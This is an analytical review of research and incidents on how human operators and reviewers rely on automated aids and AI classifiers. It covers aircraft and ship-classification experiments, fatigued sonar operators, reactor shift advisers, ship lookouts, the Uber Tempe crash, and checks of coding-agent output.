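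The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The advice could be right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn estimated how this rate varied with a person's background in AI, a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and practical experience:

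| Measure | Rate at the lowest score | Peak rate | Rate at the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot use it about as much as they should.

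The evidence for the rise is stronger than for the fall. Three-quarters of the combined scores were below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The estimates for the most knowledgeable people therefore depend on few participants and on the shape of the curve the researchers chose to fit. The outcome measure also counts every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower rate among experts could mean that they rejected more bad advice or that they ignored good and bad advice alike.

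A more serious difficulty is that most participants could hardly do the task. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People with so little ability had almost no independent judgement to lose, and following an adviser described as well trained would have been sensible. Participants were about one percentage point less likely to switch for each extra practice aircraft they got right. The experiment is informative about how the public responds to advice on an unfamiliar task, but much less so about how trained operators respond when they already know what the aircraft look like.

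### Cadets with the same task

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, and the public sample got 52%.

Kahn and colleagues measured commission errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice accuracy, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The trial counts suggest that these figures include rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the wrong advice, so they could not switch to it. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice would have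 contradicted cadets' first answers in 77% of cases and the public's in 52%. Cadets would then have given up about 11% of their correct first answers and the public about 35%, a larger gap than the published one.

This is encouraging evidence that some future officers can keep a correct judgement when an aid contradicts it, but it does not show that military training produced the difference. The public sample took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, and only 45% of the invited cadets completed it. Cadets may also differ from other students in ways the researchers did not measure.

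Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. This count appears to include people who had already given the answer the AI recommended, so it is poor evidence of distrust.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young public sample. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. However, the experimenters randomised whether the advice was right, so the description did not indicate how accurate the advice would be. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told, but the result does not show that they could tell good advice from bad.

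### Learning how reliable an aid is

An operator who uses an aid for weeks can learn from its track record as well as its description. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, studied this with a task much like that of the radar operator who checks a classifier. They re-analysed data from 240 students in three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. The students used written rules to sort ships on a map into six types, such as cargo vessel.

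For each ship, a student chose a type and rated their confidence. The student then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct answer, and the student estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. The aid's true reliability changed without warning in most conditions. In one, it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then recovered. Students' estimates followed these changes with a lag, and the most recent result had a large effect on them.

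Strickland and colleagues compared several mathematical models of this learning. A simple one is the *delta rule*, in which people correct their estimate by a fixed fraction of their last error:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the speed of learning. The best model overall used two such estimates, one slow and one fast. People go by the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, and then switch to the fast one. In one group, the average values were about 0.03 for slow learning, 0.35 for fast learning and 31 percentage points for the threshold. Suppose that a person with these values starts with both estimates at 90%:

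| What the aid does | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate the person uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an error | 87% | 59% | 87% |
| Makes a second error | 85% | 38% | 38% |
| Gets the next one right | 85% | 60% | 85% |

A single error by the aid hardly affects confidence in it, two in a row destroy that confidence, and one success restores it. Real students varied widely around this pattern. In the condition where the aid's reliability fell from 90% to 70% for 40 ships, a model with no learning best described 47% of the students whose data clearly favoured one model.

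Operators in the field may learn even less than the students, who found out the correct answer within seconds of every decision. A watchkeeper who accepts a wrong classification of a distant ship may never discover the mistake and will probably remember it as a success. The errors she does notice will usually be separated by many correct answers. If an aid went from one error in 1,000 contacts to one in 100, her slow estimate of its reliability would fall by only about one percentage point, even though there would be ten times as many errors to catch.

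Strickland and colleagues point out that the students' only task was classifying ships, whereas operators in safety-critical work often have several tasks. They suggest that busy operators might stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier conclusions about it. Secondary duties could then weaken judgement in another way, because a reviewer might keep giving an aid the same weight after its reliability had changed. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. The models also predict students' estimates of the aid's reliability, not whether they accepted its advice.

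### Undersea threats and a night without sleep

Fatigue is another condition that might make operators lean on an aid. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested this with active-duty military personnel formally trained in undersea threat detection. The work is to search sonar images of the seabed for dangerous objects, which are often so rare that a whole search finds none. The automatic system draws a dashed circle around possible targets, and the operator accepts or rejects each one. The system misses some targets, which operators must find themselves.

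The analysis covered 36 people who stayed awake for about 24 hours and completed four search sessions. Each set of images contained five targets of the main type and five of other types. Participants worked without the aid in one session, at 7 a.m. or 6 p.m., and with it in the other three. The last two sessions began after midnight and at 7 the next morning.

| Session | Main targets found | False cues accepted | Correct cues rejected | How well confidence separated hits from false alarms |
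|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, no aid | 78.7% | – | – | 0.74 |
| Alert, with aid | 79.4% | 26.8% | 21.7% | 0.75 |
| After midnight, with aid | 80.5% | 21.2% | 17.4% | 0.71 |
| Next morning, with aid | 78.3% | 23.1% | 19.4% | 0.70 |

In the last column, 1 means that people were always more confident about real targets than about false alarms, and 0.5 means that their confidence did not help distinguish the two. This figure fell by the final session because people became more confident about their false alarms. Their accuracy did not decline, even though their average search time fell from 103 minutes when they first used the aid to 73 minutes in the last search.

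The operators rejected roughly three-quarters of the false cues even after a night without sleep. They did much better than Skitka's students, who followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives in her cockpit simulation. Training may explain some of the difference, and people also have a reason to keep checking an aid that often raises false alarms. The operators trusted the aid less as they grew tired, but they accepted false cues at about the same rate.

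The study gives weaker evidence on whether the aid protected operators from fatigue, because nobody worked without it when tired. Operators had also had more practice by the end, which could have hidden a decline. The percentage of targets found combines those the aid marked with those it missed. Each session had only five main targets, and the aid marked most of them, so the study could reveal little about how often tired operators would catch targets the aid missed.

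The change in confidence matters because commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. A tired operator may find as many threats as before but indicate less reliably which findings need a second opinion. Smith and colleagues gave the operators no other duties during the searches, so the results cannot show whether extra work would have a similar effect.

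### Smaller crews in the combat information centre

Navies have a strong financial reason to give each watchkeeper more to do. *Measuring the Impact of Advanced Technology on Manning Combat Information Centers* (Martin, Campbell and Cannon-Bowers, 1999) describes a US Navy project to halve the team that conducts air defence. It cites an estimate that removing 23 combat-systems posts from each of 32 planned destroyers would save $1.3 billion in direct costs over 35 years. That is about $50,000 a year per post, or $1.2 million a year per ship.

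The project also proposed ways to help the remaining crew handle the extra work. New workstations would combine several displays, accept spoken commands and help people manage competing tasks. Software agents modelled on expert operators would take over some of the work and explain what they were doing. The project would use another model to divide duties so that team members needed to talk to each other less. Martin and colleagues recognised that automation could reduce work in quiet periods and increase it in busy ones, and that monitoring the automation and diagnosing its faults would add work.

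They planned to compare existing Aegis teams with teams half that size using the new equipment. Success would mean that the smaller teams performed at least as well. The planned measures were response time, accuracy, time available for decisions, communication, coordination, workload and situational awareness. None was a specific count of the system's misclassifications that the crew detected. A smaller team could respond faster, report a lighter workload and achieve higher overall accuracy while catching fewer of the software's mistakes, as Skitka's aided students did.

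The method could easily have included such a measure, because Martin and colleagues intended to score teams on a few critical events in each scenario. One of those events could have been a deliberate software error, such as an airliner labelled as hostile or an attacking aircraft labelled as civilian. Existing Aegis teams would have faced the same event, and a further comparison with the label hidden would have shown how teams performed unaided.

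The smaller crew saves $1.2 million per ship per year, but it would cost more than it saved if it raised the annual chance of a $1 billion loss by more than about 1 in 860. A few scenarios could not measure a risk that small directly, but they could show whether half the crew caught half as many seeded errors.

AI may now allow much larger cuts in staff. Kahn and colleagues describe the US military's Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other data to help identify targets. Using it, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. US Central Command reportedly used the same system in the 2026 war against Iran to give commands information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. These comparisons cover staffing and speed, but not how many wrongly identified targets the 20 people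 would catch.

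## Combining the watch with other work on ships, in reactors and in test vehicles

An organisation that wants a smaller crew has to decide whether the people who keep watch can also do other work. International shipping rules forbid a lookout from doing any work that could interfere with keeping watch. The US nuclear regulator created a separate safety adviser post for every reactor shift, then let plants combine it with an operator's job. Uber merged the jobs of the two people in its self-driving test cars, and about five months later one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Only the Uber case involved a classifier. The ship's lookout watches the sea and the reactor adviser watches a plant, so those two cases apply only indirectly to a person who checks software.

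### The lookout rule at sea

On a merchant ship, the *officer of the watch* is in charge of navigation and usually has a seaman on the bridge as lookout. The lookout watches and listens for other vessels, wrecks, debris and people in the water. The STCW Code, an international code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, sets out what each may do.

Section A-VIII/2 of the Code requires that a lookout be able to give full attention to the task, and it prohibits anyone from assigning or taking on other duties that could interfere with it. A person who is steering does not count as the lookout, except on small ships where the steering position has a clear all-round view and nothing impairs night vision.

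In daylight, the officer of the watch may be the only lookout. Each time, somebody must first assess the situation, including the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and establish without doubt that having only one lookout is safe. Help must also be immediately available if the situation changes.

The rule allows other work that does not interfere with looking, but not steering, which competes for attention much as the tracking task did in the Task Battery experiments. The daylight exception is harder to apply because an officer who is alone may be plotting a position or answering the radio when traffic increases, and has to notice the change before calling for help.

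In the early 1990s, the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency responsible for the Code, let governments run trials in which the officer was also the only lookout at night. It later ended the trials and kept the daylight limit. That decision is weak evidence about the danger of a lone night watch, because a trial would need many ships to measure a change in the rate of collisions, which are rare. If a ship had one serious accident every 50 years, 25 ships sailing for a year would be expected to have half an accident between them, or one if the risk doubled.

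The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reviewed merchant ship accidents from 1994 to 2003 in its *Bridge Watchkeeping Safety Study* (2004). A third of the accidents at night involved a watchkeeper alone on the bridge, and two-thirds of the vessels in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout.

Whether the first figure is alarming depends on how often officers keep watch alone at night. If *a* is the share of night accidents that involve a lone watchkeeper and *s* is the share of night hours with a lone watchkeeper, then

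relative risk per hour = a/(1 − a) × (1 − s)/s

With *a* at one-third, a lone watch would be 4.5 times as dangerous as other watches if it accounted for 10% of night hours, but no more dangerous if it accounted for a third of them. Since the Code forbids the practice, ships' official records are unlikely to show how common it is.

Tiredness also complicates the comparison. A third of the groundings in the MAIB study involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. The study attributed much of the fatigue to having only two watchkeeping officers on a ship, the master and the chief officer. Such a small crew both exhausted the officer and left nobody to help, and the two effects are hard to separate in accident figures.

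A second person may also stop a watchkeeper from doing other things while on watch. In July 2018, the cargo ship *Priscilla* ran aground off northern Scotland with one officer on the bridge, and the MAIB found that he had been watching music videos on his phone. A lookout might have seen the danger, and might also have made the officer put the phone away. Most large ships now have an alarm that goes off unless the officer responds every few minutes. It can wake a sleeping officer, but an officer who is busy with paperwork can reset it without looking outside.

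### A separate adviser for each reactor shift

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the closing signal had been sent, but it made the valve appear to have closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours after the accident began, a supervisor who had arrived for the next shift suspected the valve and had the line closed off.

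The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, responded by requiring every plant to have a *shift technical advisor* on duty by January 1980. The advisor had to assess accidents as they happened, working out what the plant was doing and whether the crew had understood it. The advisor also had to study operating experience, including problems at similar plants, so that the crew could learn from it.

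The NRC wanted advisers with an engineering or science background and training in how the plant would behave in an accident. It also wanted them to be independent enough of commercial operation that pressure to keep generating electricity would not distract them from safety. They did not have to stay in the control room as long as they could reach it within about ten minutes, so an adviser who was elsewhere was like someone on call.

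The adviser also had no authority over the crew. In a 1981 circular, the NRC described the post as advisory, with duties that included reviewing abnormal events and telling the shift supervisor how significant they were for safety. The NRC had concluded from a recent investigation that plants were using the advisers less than it had envisaged, and an adviser's independence was of little use if the crew did not consult them.

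### Merging the adviser with an operator

In 1983, the NRC's staff proposed that the operating crew itself should have engineering knowledge. The proposal would have required at least one person on each shift to hold both a bachelor's degree, or the equivalent, and a senior operator's licence by 1987. Plants would also have had to plan for all their shift supervisors to have degrees. The staff expected these changes to improve the diagnosis of problems, increase exchange between engineers and operators, and make the workforce more professional.

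The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of experts, noted in its *ACRS Report on a Proposed Rule Requiring On-Shift Engineering Expertise* (1983) that the proposal moved away from an adviser independent of the operations staff, but endorsed it anyway. Four members objected to requiring supervisors to have degrees. They agreed that each shift needed a technically competent person with a degree and a licence, but doubted that this person should be the supervisor.

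A year later, the staff had replaced the rule with a policy that let each plant choose between a separate adviser and a *dual-role post*, which combined the checking function with a senior operator's duties. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported this policy in *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984). It hoped that higher qualifications would bring better pay and status, and so attract better people to the control room over a plant's decades of operation.

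Three members added their own comments. Jesse Ebersole opposed the merger because he thought a crew needed the perspective of somebody outside it. He conceded that some advisers were so inexperienced that they could do more harm than good, but blamed the way plants had recruited them. Harold Lewis preferred the combined post and complained that the committee had avoided repeating its earlier preference for it. David Ward wanted to abolish the separate post eventually. He thought engineering ability would be more useful in a supervisor with authority than in a "back-seat driver", and that engineers on call at the site could provide deeper support.

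Ebersole based his argument on the Air Florida crash of January 1982, in which a Boeing 737 took off from Washington in snow and hit the 14th Street bridge. He believed a third person in the cockpit would have prevented the crash. In their reply (NRC, 1984), the staff reported that they had telephoned the investigator in charge, who said the investigation had concluded otherwise. They also cited a 1981 presidential task force, which found that safety did not justify adding a third crew member to new airliners. Accidents had decreased since the mid-1960s, when two-person jets entered domestic service.

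Neither side's evidence settles the question. The decrease in accidents could have had many causes, including better aircraft. The Air Florida crash also fits Ebersole's argument poorly, because the crew already had a different perspective. The first officer noticed that the engine readings looked wrong and said so during the take-off run, but the captain did not act on the warning and continued.

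The staff conceded Ebersole's main point, that a person in the dual role would find it harder to keep a "diverse" perspective. But they thought the role's advantages would make up for this, because the person would combine engineering knowledge with operating experience and the crew would accept them more readily.

The disagreement comes down to two probabilities. An adviser corrects a crew's mistake only by noticing it and then persuading the crew to act:

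P(corrected) = P(adviser notices) × P(crew acts, given that the adviser notices)

Suppose a separate adviser notices 60% of the crew's wrong diagnoses and the crew acts on half of the warnings. This corrects 30% of the mistakes. If a dual-role operator notices only 35% but the crew acts on 90% of the warnings, 31.5% are corrected. With a less experienced crew or a more respected adviser, the separate adviser could easily correct more mistakes than the dual-role operator. The letters don't include measurements of either probability, although the NRC could have estimated both by giving simulator crews a fault that was easy to misdiagnose.

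The NRC adopted the policy in October 1985 and favoured the dual-role post. In a 1986 letter, it told plants they could eliminate the separate post by combining it with one of the senior operator posts they already had to fill. The debate had concentrated on whether one person could perform both functions, but combining the posts also let a plant run a shift with one fewer person.

### When an emergency calls for both jobs

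The value of that extra person depends on when the duties conflict. At the Vermont Yankee plant, the shift technical advisor also led the fire brigade. NRC staff concluded that the two duties were incompatible because a fire could cause the event that the advisor was supposed to assess.

Another NRC memo applied the same reasoning to the rest of a minimum crew. The shift supervisor had to stay in charge of the site, the control-room operator had to stay at the controls, and the adviser had to be readily available to the control room in an emergency, so none of them could serve on the fire brigade.

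By this reasoning, the chance that a secondary duty will occupy someone at the moment they are needed is a better test of that duty than the share of their time it takes. Suppose that firefighting takes up 0.1% of an adviser's hours, but that fires cause a fifth of the events that need an accident assessment. The adviser would be free 99.9% of the time, yet unavailable in 20% of the emergencies. A content moderator who also answers users' complaints could have the same problem, since a violent event may produce a surge in both complaints and content to review.

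On 29 April 1991, hydrogen caught fire in the main generator at the Maine Yankee plant. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-77*, the plant had to staff the fire brigade while also carrying out many other tasks. A senior operator and auxiliary operators from another shift happened to be available immediately. The NRC warned other plants that poor control of staffing could leave them with too few people for all the tasks an event required.

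The NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-44* (1993) describes an event that affected two reactors at once. The shift had an unusual number of staff, who were not used to the tasks this arrangement gave them, and both factors affected how well they responded. A person who can do each of two jobs well may therefore struggle with an unfamiliar combination of them, which matters for employers who add duties only when somebody is absent.

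These notices are good evidence that a shift's workload increases in emergencies, but they do little to show that dual-role operators make worse diagnoses than separate advisers, because neither event allows a comparison between the two. The NRC also listed shift staffing among its generic safety issues, which are problems that may affect many plants.

The regulator has since moved further from requiring a dedicated adviser. In 2024, it proposed licensing rules for new reactor designs, known as Part 53, that would require a plant to explain how its crew would have access to engineering expertise, but would not require a separate adviser on each shift. Some of the new designs are meant to stay safe for long periods without human action, which would give a remote expert time to respond. That argument supports relying on an on-call expert for a slow problem that the crew has recognised, but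 not for one that nobody in the control room has noticed.

### From two operators to one in Uber's test cars

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group developed software that drove modified Volvo cars on its own along mapped routes. Because the software was still under development, a human operator had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator had to keep their hands above the steering wheel and one foot above the brake pedal.

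At first, each car carried two people. According to the *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the person in the driver's seat watched how the car drove and was ready to intervene. The co-pilot identified abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped with navigation, communicated with the base and used a laptop to label unusual events for the engineers.

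In September and October 2017, Uber combined these duties in one job. It had installed a tablet that let the driver record an event with one or two touches while the car was moving, and said that one person could now do both tasks. The change also let it put more test cars on the road. The operator in the later crash had begun training as a co-pilot and started working alone on 25 October.

The added duty was small, but it required the operator to look away from the road. Labelling was easier on the tablet than on the laptop, but the person in the driver's seat had not previously had to do it at all. Comparing only the old and new labelling tasks would have shown an improvement, even though the driver's duties had increased.

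### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted movement |
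|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

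The software detected her early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people who crossed away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was expected to take over during that second, but the car did not warn her until an alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. By then, the software could not have avoided the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow it to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

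Like a ship's lookout, the operator had to watch the scene herself and act if the car did not. She was not checking a series of classifications, such as whether the object was a vehicle or a bicycle, and the software gave her no signal that it was uncertain, so her failure was an omission error.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. When the software first detected her, the car was still coming out of a curve, and a driver might reasonably have been looking elsewhere. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from her. The investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time.

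That estimate looks cautious. Police tests suggested that the car could brake at 0.92 g, so from 44 mph it would stop in about 70 feet. A driver 243 feet away would have had 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, before having to brake, assuming the brakes reached full force immediately. Braking later could also have helped, because slowing the car would have given the woman more time to cross. In Volvo's simulations, the car's own emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of 20 versions of her movement. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Uber had switched that system off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

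### The phone and the tablet

Video from inside the car showed that the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, during an earlier lap on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The final one began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

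She told investigators that she had been using the work tablet, but its records showed that she had last touched it more than 19 minutes earlier, when the software handed over control and she recorded the event before switching the software back on. Nothing on the tablet had required her attention since. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. Before the drive, the camera had recorded her taking out a phone and placing it low in the console, out of the camera's view. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

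The reviewer was using her phone, not doing the tablet task that was part of her job. The crash is therefore not an example of a reviewer missing a danger because she was busy with secondary duties, and it could have happened even if Uber had removed the tablet.

The merger may still have mattered in another way, because it removed the person in the passenger seat. The NTSB said a second operator could notice a hazard and remind the driver of her responsibilities. She would have found it much harder to watch a television show for most of a trip with a colleague beside her. The investigators concluded that the merger had increased the demands on the remaining operator and reduced the safeguards. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency among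 the contributing causes.

Complacency is a plausible explanation, because the operator had driven that route 73 times in autonomous mode and Uber's cars had completed it about 50,000 times. But she put the phone in place before the car left the garage, so boredom during that trip cannot explain the decision. She might have learned from earlier trips that the car could be left alone, or simply been willing to break the rule. The investigation did not compare her behaviour with how she drove an ordinary car.

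Other operators also used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number could have been much higher, because managers rarely looked at the videos, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible offence. The merger also removed the colleague best placed to make such a report.

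Uber's videos could have provided a much better test than the crash. The company had footage from before and after the merger, and many of the same people must have driven under both arrangements. A random sample from each period would have shown whether they watched the road less when they worked alone. Counting glances at the tablet separately from glances elsewhere could also have distinguished the effect of the extra duty from that of the missing colleague. The NTSB does not report such a comparison.

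### Comparing the cases

| Question | Ship's lookout | Reactor adviser | Test-car operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the person watch? | The sea and other traffic | The plant and the crew's diagnosis | The road and the car's driving |
| What did the organisation decide? | No interfering duties, with a daylight exception for the officer | Plants could merge the post with an operator's from 1985 | One operator from autumn 2017, two again from December 2018 |
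| What evidence followed? | Accident figures without the number of hours spent on lone watches | Reports of individual emergencies | A second-by-second record of one crash |
| What comparison is missing? | Similar ships with and without a separate lookout at night | Crews with separate and dual-role advisers | The same operators alone and in pairs |

The crash came soon after the merger, but the timing is almost no evidence that the two are connected. Uber's crash records start in September 2016, about 18 months before the collision, and operators worked alone for roughly the last five of those months. If a fatal crash had been equally likely in every month, a single crash would have had a 28% chance (5/18) of falling in the solo period. Uber made the change partly to run more cars, and more driving in those five months would raise that percentage.

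When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, after the crash, it put a second person in each car, who handled the tablet and also watched the road. It made several other changes too, so any improvement in safety would not show how much the second person contributed. Uber limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, switched Volvo's emergency braking back on, and corrected the software that had discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. A camera system now warned operators who looked away for several seconds, and nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. A simulation suggested that the new software alone would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact.

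The reactor debate is the most useful for identifying what is lost when duties are combined. The NRC's staff openly accepted some loss of independence in exchange for experience and acceptance by the crew, whereas Uber mainly considered whether one person could operate the tablet and drive. The ship's rule is more cautious because it treats interference as a reason to refuse a duty before anyone has shown that it causes accidents. That caution is defensible when a missed danger can kill people and the organisation cannot count the dangers that lone watchkeepers miss.

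## How reviewing an AI classifier differs from standing a watch

A ship's lookout and Uber's test-car operator both watched a scene that kept changing, and neither could go back to a moment they had missed. A person who reviews an AI classifier usually works through separate items, such as posts, mammograms or exam answers, and each one stays the same until she decides. This makes reviewing easier than standing a watch in some ways. But a lookout sees the sea directly and will often find out about a ship he has missed. A reviewer may see only a summary of the evidence, or only the items the classifier has picked out, and may never hear about her mistakes.

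### Separate items that can wait

Independent judgement should be easier when items can wait. The reviewer doesn't have to keep track of a changing situation, can take a phone call without missing anything, and can spend as long as needed on a hard case. This is an inference from the nature of the work, not a measured result, and the advantage disappears if a quota sets the pace.

People who used to do the job may also find it natural to judge separate items for themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and concluded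 that they could not check everything that way. One said that the layout of the answers had made them revert to "old habits".

This is the opposite of complacency, which is encouraging for an organisation that keeps former operators as reviewers. But these graders had almost no experience of AI grading, so they had not yet seen the system get hundreds of answers right. The workshops also explored only how the graders approached and felt about the task, and did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes they found.

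When work can wait, a reviewer can also leave it and return later. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom used *AI agents*, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One would give an agent a task, do something else and come back to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent wrote code. Neither habit has to cause harm, as long as the person examines the result properly afterwards.

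### Checking a summary instead of the evidence

An agent typically returns finished work with a sign that it succeeded, such as a list of passed tests. Independent judgement is harder in this case because the reviewer has to check the evidence behind that sign. Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people managed to do so.

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, which broke a stated requirement but passed the checks. In one of these, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

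Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. For most of the 71 tasks, they did some checking of their own, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
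| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest loss was in 25 tasks where participants checked something, but nothing relevant to the defect. Rerunning the supplied billing example, for instance, might not reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work, which gave them a second opinion from the same source. In five tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but misread it, much as Manzey's students opened the right readings but did not take them in.

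All participants could open the code, so the study shows what people do when the evidence is available but a summary looks reassuring. A reviewer who receives only the summary would presumably do worse. Everyone had to use the agent, so the study has no unaided baseline, and some participants might have made the same mistakes in code they wrote themselves. Skill clearly mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people.

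Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Those who caught a defect then had to spend time fixing it, so the difference doesn't show that more time leads to better checking.

### Mistakes that never come to light

A moderator may never discover that they wrongly cleared a threatening post, just as a watchkeeper may never discover that they accepted a wrong classification of a distant ship. This should make independent judgement harder to maintain, and researchers have measured part of the effect.

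Participants in Dissanayake's study missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident about their incorrect work as about their correct work, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have done little to identify the errors. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received this feedback, so the improvement may also reflect practice.

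Seeing the agent fail may make people check more carefully only for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task separated the two. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It resembles the learning model fitted to the ship-classification students, in which a single success could restore confidence in an aid.

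Feedback on real cases can take years. The Swedish MASAI trial, which tested AI in breast screening on about 106,000 women, enrolled its last participants in December 2022. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, all participants had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, and only then could the researchers assess the cancers that screening had missed. Most workplaces don't follow up this way on the items their reviewers clear.

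### Errors that repeat and then change

A classifier that misclassifies a coded insult in one post will tend to do so in every post that contains it. This repetition can help the reviewer, because once she recognises the pattern she can search for other examples. The graders in the workshops similarly proposed concentrating on the kinds of answer that the AI marked badly.

Repetition also makes failures cluster. Suppose all 10 of a classifier's misses in a batch contain the same insult, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of knowing it. On average she still leaves 2 in place, as she would if the misses were unrelated. But she leaves none in four batches out of five and all 10 in the fifth, and those 10 may be aimed at the same person.

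A repeated error can also change the reviewer's own judgement. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, some with help from a simulated AI that gave wrong recommendations on patterns that were 60% dark. Participants with the AI misclassified about a third of these patterns, while those without it misclassified 4%. A second phase tested whether people had acquired the bias. The error rate on the same kind of pattern was 24% among people who had used the AI without a warning, 15% among those who had used it with a warning, and 6% among those who had never used it.

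A reviewer who has learned the classifier's mistake will repeat it when she works alone. Comparing her results with and without the classifier would then show little difference and wrongly suggest that she was judging independently. This is another reason to test her before she starts using the classifier and to compare her with colleagues who have never used it.

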